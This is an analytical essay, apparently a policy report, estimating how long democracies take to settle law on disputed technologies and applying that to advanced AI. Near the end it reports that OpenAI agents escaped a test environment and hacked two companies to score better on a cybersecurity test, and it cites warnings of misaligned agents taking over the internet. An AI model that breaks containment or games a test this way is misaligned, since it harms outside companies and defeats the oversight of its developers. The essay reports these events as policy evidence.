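The state laws in force let a company build and sell any AI system it likes, provided it publishes its safety plans and reports what goes wrong. The EU goes further by banning some uses and setting conditions for selling others. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to order a dangerous general-purpose model off the market. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release such a model, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. China controls the launch of AI services to the public. None of these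 laws requires a company to ask permission before building a more powerful system.

Lawmakers did address that question for some earlier technologies. British scientists have needed a licence for each project on human embryos since 1991, and the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped private companies from building reactors. Of the three federal AI proposals, only the SAFE AI Act comes close to addressing it, since it would let officials limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI development.

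The difference matters because a model can do harm before its release. Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A rule that applies only once a model is sold would have come too late for those incidents. By the time a model is ready for sale, its developer has also paid to train it and has a strong reason to argue for release, which is an early form of the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

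Starting with disclosure still has advantages. Officials who have to license development need to know which projects are dangerous, and incident reports and audits can help them find out. A bad disclosure rule is also easier to correct than a bad ban. But disclosure only prepares for a later decision about development, and legislators may feel less urgency to make that decision once they have passed some law.

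Public alarm about general-purpose AI can be dated to March 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause made news around the world and Italy's data protection regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT. The EU's duties on such models began to apply 2.4 years later. The wait for its duties on high-risk uses is harder to measure, because the expert group of 2018 was not clearly a response to public alarm. Counted from the group's appointment, that wait will be 9.5 years. The United States still had no national statute in December 2026, 3.7 years after the alarm began. The EU's 2.4 years cover only the rules for companies selling these models. No democracy has yet settled by law whether anyone may build a more powerful one, so the length of that wait is still unknown.

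## An estimate in years from the cases together

One way to estimate that wait is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects past cases similar to the new one, records how long each took, and uses the spread of those times as a first forecast. The forecaster then adjusts it for whatever is unusual about the new case.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People who plan from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic, and records of similar projects correct for this. Kahneman's favourite example was a team he joined to write a school curriculum, which expected to finish in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. After making that estimate, one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

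Choosing the class is the hard part, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls it a matter of "both art and science". A class of disputed technologies is more relevant than a class of all laws, which would contain thousands of mostly routine cases, but it is very small.

### Eighteen decisions

The numbers in brackets are years since public alarm.

| Case | Public alarm | First binding national rule | Settled law | Instrument | Crisis, existing law or court ruling |
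|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, US | August 1945 | January 1947 (1.4) | August 1954 (9.0) | Statute | Crisis |
| Thalidomide, US | July 1962 | October 1962 (0.3) | October 1962 (0.3) | Statute | Crisis, existing law |
| Companies' personal data, US | 1966 | 1971, credit bureaus only (5) | None (over 60) | Statute | None |
| Computer files on people, Sweden | 1970 | July 1973 (3.0) | July 1973 (3.0) | Statute | None |
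| Recombinant DNA research, US | April 1975 | None by November 1996 (over 21) | None (over 21) | Guidelines | None |
| Embryo research, Britain | July 1982 | August 1991 (9.0) | August 1991 (9.0) | Statute | None |
| Gene technology, Denmark | About January 1983 | Mid-1986 (3.5) | June 1991 (8.5) | Statute | None |
| Genetic engineering, West Germany | Mid-1984 | July 1987, wastewater only (3.0) | Mid-1990 (6.0) | Regulation, then statute | Court ruling |
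| Genetically modified crops, EU | End of 1996 | April 2004 (7.3) | April 2015 (18.3) | EU regulations, then directive | Existing law |
| Stem cells, Britain | November 1998 | January 2001 (2.2) | January 2001 (2.2) | Secondary legislation | Existing law |
| Stem cells, Germany | November 1998 | July 2002 (3.6) | July 2002 (3.6) | Statute | Existing law |
| Stem cells, Canada | November 1998 | March 2004 (5.4) | Unclear (5.4 or more) | Statute | None |
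| Stem cells, US | November 1998 | None (over 28) | None (over 28) | Funding decisions | None |
| Online safety, Britain | October 2017 | November 2020, video sharing only (3.1) | Too early (7.4 or more) | Statute | None |
| Gene-edited plants, EU | July 2018 | Due July 2028 (over 8.4) | Too early (over 8.4) | EU regulation | Existing law, court ruling |
| General-purpose AI, EU | March 2023 | August 2025 (2.4) | Too early (2.4 or more) | EU regulation | None |
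| General-purpose AI, US | March 2023 | None (over 3.7) | None (over 3.7) | None | None |
| Social media age limit, Australia | May 2024 | December 2025 (1.6) | Too early (1.6 or more) | Amended statute | Existing law |

A few entries required judgment. For modified crops, the table starts from the rules made in response to the alarm, because the 1990 directives came before the alarm. Denmark's ban on releases did not last, so its settled law is the 1991 approval system. Canada's status is unclear because its Supreme Court struck down much of the licensing system in 2010.

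For laws too recent to count as settled, the table gives the time until their main duties became binding. If such a law later passes the five-year test, it will count as settled from the date those duties became binding.

### The median of the completed cases

Nine of the 18 decisions have reached settled law. They took 0.3, 2.2, 3.0, 3.6, 6.0, 8.5, 9.0, 9.0 and 18.3 years, with a median of 6.0 years.

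Nine cases can still give a rough idea of how far off that median might be. If they are independent draws from a large population of similar disputes, each has an even chance of falling below the population's true median, like a coin toss. The true median lies outside the range from the second-shortest case to the second-longest only if at most one case falls below it, or at least eight do. That happens in 20 of the 512 possible sequences of nine tosses, about 4% of the time. The range from 2.2 to 9.0 years therefore has about a 96% probability of covering the true median. Penn State's statistics lesson *For A Median* explains the method and advises choosing the interval before looking at the data.

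That interval is for the typical case, and a single new case could easily fall outside it. On the same assumptions, a tenth case would have an 80% chance of falling between the shortest and longest of the nine, which are a few months and 18 years.

First binding rules came sooner. Fourteen of the 18 cases have one, and the median wait was about three years.

### Adding the unfinished cases

These medians are too low, because they leave out every country that is still waiting. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to study survival, makes use of unfinished cases for as long as somebody observed them. It estimates S(t), the share of cases still waiting after t years:

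S(t) = product of (1 − d/n), over every time up to t at which a case finished

Here n is the number of cases still waiting and under observation just before that time, and d is the number that finished at that time. A censored case counts in n only until observation of it stops.

We can add recombinant DNA research in the United States to the nine completed cases and treat observation of it as ending in January 1979, 3.7 years after the alarm, when the revised guidelines took effect.

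| Years since alarm | Cases still waiting (n) | Cases that finished (d) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2.2 | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3.0 | 8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3.6 | 7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 0 (recombinant DNA drops out) | 0.60 |
| 6.0 | 5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 8.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 9.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 18.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The estimated median is the first time at which S(t) is one half or less, which is still 6.0 years with one extra case. Including all nine unfinished cases, for 18 decisions in total, raises the median wait for settled law from 6.0 years to 9.0, and about 29% of cases are still unsettled after 18 years. The median wait for a first binding rule rises only to 3.5 years.

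The three longest waits are all American. In the table, the United States either passed a law within about a year of a crisis or still has no general statute. A single median for "democracies" hides this split, and Congress will probably fall at one extreme or the other.

### When guidelines take the place of a statute

The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that a censored case has the same prospects as the cases still under observation, as *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains. This is a poor assumption for recombinant DNA, because the guidelines did much of what a statute would have done. From 1979 a federal law was therefore much less likely than in countries still debating. In the worked example S(t) falls to zero, which implies that every country eventually legislates.

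Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient dies of something other than the disease under study. They treat the other death as a competing outcome, meaning one that prevents the event of interest or makes it much less likely. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* warns that the Kaplan-Meier method exaggerates how often the event happens when there are competing outcomes. Calculating the cumulative incidence instead corrects this. Each time a statute passes, one multiplies the share of cases that have so far had neither a statute nor a competing outcome by the fraction of those cases that get the statute, then adds up the results.

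If the American guidelines count as a competing outcome, the chance of settled law within ten years is 80%, compared with 88% by the Kaplan-Meier method. The chance of settled law eventually is 90% instead of 100%. The gap between the two methods would be wider with more cases like the American guidelines.

Guidelines do not always compete with a statute, as British embryo research shows, and it is hard to know in advance whether they will.

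### Other start and end points

| Count starts at | Count ends at | Cases | Median years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction of the bill | Passage | 8 completed | 0.8 |
| Public alarm | First binding rule | 14 completed | About 3 |
| Public alarm | First binding rule | All 18 | 3.5 |
| Public alarm | First broad rule | All 18 | 5.4 |
| Public alarm | Settled law | 9 completed | 6.0 |
| Technical feasibility | First binding rule | 7 completed | 8 |
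| Public alarm | Settled law | All 18 | 9.0 |

The choice of end point affects the estimate more than any refinement of the statistics. The row for broad rules excludes West Germany's wastewater regulation, Britain's video-sharing rules and the American law on credit bureaus, all of which left most of the disputed activity alone. Excluding them lengthens the median wait for a rule by almost two years.

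The feasibility row covers the seven settled cases with a datable starting point, such as the discovery of fission in 1938 or the simpler method of recombining DNA in 1973. For these cases, the median from public alarm is 3.0 years, so the technologies typically existed for several years before the public worried about them. *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes* gives the example of driverless vehicles, which first completed a long desert course in 2005. Nevada passed the first law on them in 2011. A commenter on the post adds powered flight, which began in 1903. Britain regulated it in 1920 and the United States in 1926. The post concludes that, in general, governments respond at about the pace of political cycles.

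Sorting the cases into groups is of limited help. The two crisis laws took 0.3 and 1.4 years to become binding, but those figures are misleading because the main table leaves out Britain and West Germany, which took years to adopt a full law after the thalidomide disaster. A forecast that assumes a crisis should therefore not assume a response as fast as the American one.

Changing existing law was quick in two cases, Australia's age limit (1.6 years) and British stem cells (2.2 years), and slow in two EU cases, modified crops (7.3 years) and gene-edited plants (more than 8.4 years so far). An existing statute saved time when its basic principle was not in dispute.

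Britain (9.0 years, for embryos), West Germany (6.0) and Canada all held full inquiries before passing their main statutes. In Canada, more than 14 years passed between the appointment of a royal commission and the Act. Governments tend to appoint inquiries for the hardest questions, so the inquiries did not necessarily cause the delay.

### An estimate built from stages

Adding up the time each stage of a decision took gives a second estimate, which leaves out the time a proposal spent waiting. The figures below are in months, and each comes from a real case.

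| Stage | Short | Long | Source of the two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay deliberation | 6 | 12 | France's first consensus conference; the usual Danish timetable |
| Inquiry | 10 | 28 | The EU's AI expert group; the Bundestag's commission on genetic engineering |
| Consultation | 3 | 6 | The EU on gene editing, 2022; Britain on embryos, 1986–87 |
| Drafting | 6 | 14 | West Germany's bill of 1989; the EU AI Act after its white paper |
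| Passage | 10 | 19 | West Germany's bill; Britain's Online Safety Bill |
| Application | 9 | 17 | Britain's embryo Act; the first duties under the Online Safety Act |
| Total, one after another | 44 | 96 | |

The stages take between 3.7 and 8 years if they run one after another. But a lay panel can meet while an inquiry is sitting, and officials can draft a bill while they consult on its principles. Overlapping these stages would cut the total to between 2.9 and 6.5 years. A future regulator could save more months by hiring staff and preparing guidance while the bill is still in parliament.

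Other stages have to happen in order. Legislators cannot vote on a bill before somebody writes it, and companies have no duty to comply until it becomes law. Ministers could start drafting before an inquiry reports, but participants may then suspect that the ministers have already decided, as French environmental groups did in 1997.

Nobody has yet gone through every stage at the shorter pace, so 2.9 years is closer to a minimum for a thorough process than to a forecast. The long column is not a maximum, because a disputed EU law, for example, can take over a year longer to pass than the Online Safety Bill did.

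The stages also leave out persuasion, and the outcome of the British embryo debate depended on it. A timetable can estimate when a legislature will be able to vote, but not when a majority will accept the result.

### What published studies measure

Researchers have measured how long bills take to pass much more thoroughly than how long it takes for a bill to be introduced. The largest relevant study, *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026), covers 2,139 EU laws and pending proposals from 1999 to 2024. Adopted laws took an average of 639 days, or 21 months, from proposal to signature, and 10% took more than three years. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) reports that in the 2019–2024 parliament, laws agreed at first reading took an average of 17 months, and those that needed a second reading took 39.

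Laws on disputed technologies take longer than that. The nine EU laws or packages on modified organisms, data, online platforms and AI in the earlier sections took a median of about 3.1 years, and five took more than three. Bressanelli and colleagues found that proposals took longer when they were complex, attracted more press attention or expanded the EU's powers, which likely explains part of the difference.

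They also found that crisis laws passed faster. In one model that allowed for other differences, a crisis proposal was about 78% more likely than other pending proposals to pass at any given time, though this effect varied a lot between models. Pressure from national leaders sped up proposals mainly in the first year and a half. *Time is of the essence* (Kirpsza, 2022), a separate study of 599 controversial EU laws, found that urgent proposals and those negotiated before a European election moved faster.

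Bressanelli and colleagues treated pending proposals as censored but excluded 260 that had been withdrawn or rejected, because these had ended in a different way. Their results hardly changed when they included them as cases that never reached adoption. This is reassuring for their dataset, where such cases are a small minority, but less so for a table of 18 entries in which several countries have never legislated.

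National figures include more of the preparation. *Legislative Processes in Transition* (Voermans, ten Napel and colleagues, 2012) compared ordinary lawmaking in four countries. Finland took two to three years from the first memorandum to the final vote, as did Britain for major laws. The Netherlands took about two years or more, roughly half of it in parliament. Slovenia's normal procedure took two to three months, but the country often had to pass further laws to fix earlier ones. The drafting, consultation and passage stages above total 19 to 39 months, which is consistent with the figures for Finland, Britain and the Netherlands.

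Acting under an existing statute can take years. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that American workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years to develop, averaging more than seven years. Officials already had the legal power to issue the standards, but they had to follow many procedures and expected to defend each standard in court.

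Several American measures on AI took more than a year from proposal to enactment, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The slowest took 664 days, even though it concerned only a research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service.

None of these studies measures time from when the public became alarmed. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots that use AI, proposes tracking how long institutions take to respond, but leaves the measurement to future work.

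### Reasons to distrust the estimate

The table includes cases that people argued about and left good records of, so it is not a random sample. It leaves out technologies that regulators dealt with quietly, many of which may have taken less time. It also leaves out hazards that alarmed almost nobody for a long time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and a count from then would run to many decades. Omitting the quiet cases may raise the median and omitting the slow ones may lower it, so it is unclear whether the median is too high or too low.

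The cases are not independent either, so the 96% figure is too high. Denmark, West Germany and the EU were part of the same European argument about genetic engineering, and they borrowed rules and fears from one another. The British and German stem cell decisions responded to the same discovery. If each technology counts only once, at the median of its settled cases, the nine values become six. Their median is 5.8 years, almost the same as before, but an interval with about the same coverage must now run from the lowest value to the highest, 0.3 to 9.0 years.

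Legislatures may also be getting faster. *Accountability in AI* (2021) estimated that AI had moved from general principles to EU proposals about twice as fast as data protection. Three of the four most recent first rules in the table took 1.6, 2.4 and 3.1 years. But slow decisions that began recently are still unfinished, so the completed recent cases will always look quick.

Above all, the time a decision took is different from the time it needed. British ministers put off the embryo bill for years, while Congress passed the atomic energy law quickly but soon had to replace its rules on civilian power.

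## Whether these durations apply to advanced AI

The nine disputes that reached settled law did so a median of six years after public alarm. AI differs from the technologies in those disputes in ways that could make a decision slower or faster.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

AI has so many uses that a legislature trying to regulate "AI" faces many separate questions. Amodei's essay of June 2026 alone covers product safety, lost jobs, drug approval, surveillance and geopolitics. British fertility law suggests that handling many questions together takes longer. Ministers took about two years to widen the purposes of stem cell research under an existing Act, but a general overhaul of that Act took almost five to reach royal assent. Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies within about a year by dealing with them separately. A legislature could also deal separately with whether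 anyone may build a more powerful AI system.

Much of the expertise on advanced AI is inside private companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Legislators cannot examine those models. Biologists in the 1970s published their work, which helped seven Cambridge residents learn enough in four months to recommend workable rules. Atomic energy is a closer match because the knowledge was secret. Senator McMahon's committee needed only about two months of physics lessons, but it never saw the wartime agreement with Britain and unknowingly wrote a law that broke it. Hidden expertise may therefore worsen a law more than it delays it.

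The atomic case suggests that rivalry between states can shorten debate, though it might also prolong it by giving opponents of any restriction a lasting argument. Fear of a Soviet lead helped the 1954 Act through Congress in two months. Rivalry seems to have a similar effect now. *The 30-Day problem*, a blog post by Enow, an Oxford public policy student, reports that the Pentagon ordered in January 2026 that the latest AI models be in use within 30 days of their public release.

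The best reason to expect a long wait is that people disagree about the risks. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Days later David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, portrayed the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In the 1970s, the fear of escaped germs faded within about three years because experiments kept finding no harm. Experiments could not settle the dispute over embryos, which was about values. AI raises both kinds of question, because tests can show whether an agent escapes containment but not whether people should build machines that could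 replace them.

### Reasons to expect a shorter one

Few companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator would have few to inspect. Control was even simpler in 1946, when the US government owned the whole atomic industry. But the EU's dispute over genetically modified crops was deadlocked because governments disagreed, so having fewer seed companies would not have resolved it.

Public attention to AI is high, and Australia's age limit for social media shows how fast a parliament can act when voters and both main parties agree. But European shoppers also paid close attention to genetically modified food, and the law on it took 18 years to settle. People can also focus on something other than the AI systems themselves. Amodei's June essay describes public hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties, and a vote against a data centre decides little about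 which AI systems companies may build there.

Legislators already have some AI laws to amend, and the EU took just over seven months to postpone duties under its AI Act. But existing laws have saved time only when their basic principle was settled, and whether to build more powerful systems is still an open question. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), even the lead sponsors of the three main American state AI laws asked AI developers to agree immediately on a pacing framework. They called coordinated efforts to slow development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

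AI could help to draft bills, sort consultation responses or explain evidence to a lay panel, which is help that no earlier legislature had. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the software tasks they complete. They do worse on messier tasks, however, and persuading a majority is very messy. In the historical cases drafting took 6 to 14 months, so faster drafting could save at most about a year. It would not have shortened the British wait for a parliamentary slot or changed any minds. Lobbyists can use the same tools, which could lead to more amendments. Even without AI, members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments to the GDPR.

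### How far AI moves while a law is pending

METR, an evaluation group, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It pays skilled people to attempt software tasks, times them, and runs each agent on the same tasks. It then estimates the agent's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes successfully half the time.

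GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post by a METR employee, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. From there, the trend since 2019 would put the best model at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to the corrected figure in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

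METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months. Metavert reports a shorter doubling time, about 129 days, since 2023. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow at each rate during three of the historical waits.

| Median wait | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of a bill to passage (0.8 years) | 2.6 times | 4.8 times |
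| Public alarm to first binding rule (3 years) | 35 times | 360 times |
| Public alarm to settled law (6 years) | 1,250 times | 130,000 times |

Starting from tasks that take a person 12 hours, three years of growth would lead to tasks that take about ten weeks at the slower rate, or more than two years at the faster one. The largest figure in the table implies tasks of almost 800 working years, which shows that extrapolating that far is unreasonable. Even over three years, the margin of error in the faster rate allows for growth by a factor of about 120 to 1,500.

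The measurements have other weaknesses. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate. In May, METR added a warning that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and many newer models have no published figure. METR had introduced the measure 14 months earlier, so AI passed the range it can reliably cover in less time than the EU usually takes to pass a law.

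More capable AI does not necessarily make a law obsolete. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted since 1990, partly because for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. Legislators might find it easier to agree on a limit that no AI developer has yet reached. But if AI keeps improving at its current pace, developers could reach that limit in a few years, and debate over it would reopen much sooner than it did for embryos.

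### How much time the slowdown proposals would give

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", would not by itself give societies more time to deliberate. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that its 1,224 signatories asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development, not to slow it now. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They reasoned that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

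In a September essay, Amodei wrote of gaining "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws that would include a speed limit, requiring developers to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

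On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, so the delay would depend on how long that took.

| Proposal | Length | Share of a three-year wait for a first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days per model | 1% |
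| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | At least 4% |
| Amodei's legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days per model | 5 to 8% |
| The open letter of March 2023 | At least six months | At least 17% |
| The slowdown Amodei hopes for | One to two years | 33 to 67% |
| The 2025 statement on superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | No fixed length |

More than 50,000 people had signed the 2025 statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it.

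The percentages for waiting periods are too low, because a developer would have to wait again after every new model. If a developer built a new model every six months and all progress stopped during the wait, a 90-day wait would stretch each six months to nine, so three years of progress would take four and a half. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add less than three months to the three years. The real delay would be smaller, since staff and older models could keep working. But a fixed wait matters more as AI speeds up. If each model helped to build the next, a 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four new models a year, however fast the models worked.

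These proposals are mainly meant to give engineers time for safety work. Amodei treats the extra time for public deliberation as an additional benefit. The fixed lengths are all far shorter than the six-year median for settled law, but shorter periods have sometimes been enough. Cambridge, which could borrow the NIH's technical rules, passed its ordinance about seven months after its halt began. West Germany, which had a nearly finished bill, passed its law within six months of the Hoechst ruling. A short pause would therefore help most if it came late, when legislators already had a text to debate.

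### Whether a pause produces deliberation

Supporters of a pause can point to the Cambridge halt. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the city's review board worked under the threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules acceptable to the council. Civic groups in six other American cities also worked out local rules, and none simply adopted the federal guidelines. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the time spent on deliberation did no lasting harm to the research.

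Sceptics can point to the EU's halt on modified crops, which lasted more than five years. It gave the EU time to write rules on labelling and tracing, but governments disagreed about the crops as much afterwards as before. Amodei raises a different objection to the 2023 proposal for a pause. The models of that time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers that worried people. Amodei thinks studying today's models would be worth the time. His argument is about research, and it offers little evidence on whether voters would use a pause well.

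How long a decision takes seems to depend on whether somebody influential needs one. Harvard wanted its laboratory and Hoechst wanted its insulin plant. Europe's seed companies also wanted a decision, but the governments blocking them did not. A binding halt on AI training would give some very rich companies a strong reason to want a statute, although they might find it easier to lobby to end the halt. A voluntary wait of 14 days puts little pressure on anyone.

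### Whether a temporary law would count as authorization

A legislature that cannot agree on a permanent law could pass one that expires after perhaps two years. Enow suggests letting companies experiment under "temporary rules that inform permanent legislation". A temporary law could meet the definition of democratic authorization, since elected bodies would still have to debate the technology and set conditions for it. Issues in Science and Technology argues that specialists and the public should review a technology repeatedly as it changes, and an expiry date forces at least one review.

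The main objection is that some effects of a technology outlast the law that allowed it. If a developer used a two-year permission to build a system that anyone could download, copies would remain after the law expired. Denmark's 1986 gene technology law largely avoided this problem. Parliament had to revise the law within about five years, and in the meantime it banned nearly all releases of genetically engineered organisms, so little could happen that a later parliament could not undo.

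Temporary rules can also become permanent through routine renewal. Every year since 1996, Congress has renewed its ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos, without settling what scientists may do.

A temporary restriction is easier to defend than a temporary permission because it leaves later legislators with more choices. However, companies may only have to wait for the restriction to lapse. Legislators could prevent that by keeping it in force until they vote to replace it. A temporary permission seems adequate only for things that people can still reverse when it ends.

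### Whether national law is enough

The United States could legislate on AI without waiting for other countries to agree, as Britain did with embryo research, which it has licensed since 1991. American law would reach most of the leading developers, but an AI agent built elsewhere could still attack American computers, whereas embryo research abroad does not endanger anyone in Britain. National control of atomic energy is a discouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union had its own bomb within a few years despite American secrecy.

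In his September plan, Amodei therefore calls for democracies to coordinate first and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments, though he admits that verifying their compliance would be hard. There are small signs of progress, such as a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. But White describes mixed reactions to the plan among policymakers around the world in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

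Waiting for a treaty would lengthen the process considerably. The first binding treaty on data protection opened for signature eight years after Sweden passed its national law. A country could pass its own law sooner, but that law could delay the most powerful AI only for about as long as the country's developers led their foreign rivals. If American companies led by a year, a two-year halt in the United States alone would leave decisions about the most powerful AI to people in other countries during the second year.

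### Regulatory capture and self-policing

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that the requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. West Germany's experience gives this argument some support. Its chemical companies accepted a law on genetic engineering more readily than its research institutes did, partly because the companies could afford the lawyers.

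But a rule that benefits a company can also be one the public needs. The German law, for example, brought official checks on factories and laboratories. Legislators can also exempt small developers. Amodei's June proposal would have required testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold addresses much of Sacks's complaint, but it would exempt the smaller models that safety advocates also worry about, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

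Without binding rules, the companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026, six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

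The historical essay in Issues in Science and Technology warns against such self-policing, partly because scientists are poor at predicting how the public and politicians will respond to their inventions, so they cannot know where the limits should be. Self-policing worked for a time with recombinant DNA, but the NIH could cut off a scientist's funding and the public could read its guidelines. The accord, by contrast, depends on the companies keeping their promises and on commercial rivals all holding back. The accord may still reduce the pressure for a statute.

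### The break-ins as focusing events

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its own training, and that its head, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The employees' letter appeared a week after the disclosure, and Amodei gave the break-ins as one of two reasons for the September essay. The break-ins clearly moved AI safety up the political agenda, so they count as focusing events.

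No federal law has followed yet. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political inaction in Washington in mid-September, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws at the start of December, 19 weeks after the disclosure. Congress took about three months to respond to the thalidomide scandal but a year to respond to Hiroshima, so it is too early to say that this opportunity has passed.

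The response was slower partly because the harm was hard to see. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Americans in 1962 could check their medicine cabinets for thalidomide, but few people had reason to think the hacks affected them. The other conditions for a fast law are mixed. Legislators had already published a draft bill in June, and the industry is divided, with some of its leaders asking for regulation.

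AI legislation is weakest in political support. The senators behind the atomic and drug laws each ran a committee, and both had a president who wanted a law. Democrats sponsor most of the current AI proposals. They take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), so they will be able to hold hearings and schedule votes. But Trump has vowed not to "stifle" AI and could veto whatever they pass. A more harmful incident might change that, and Congress would be better prepared for it than it was in July.
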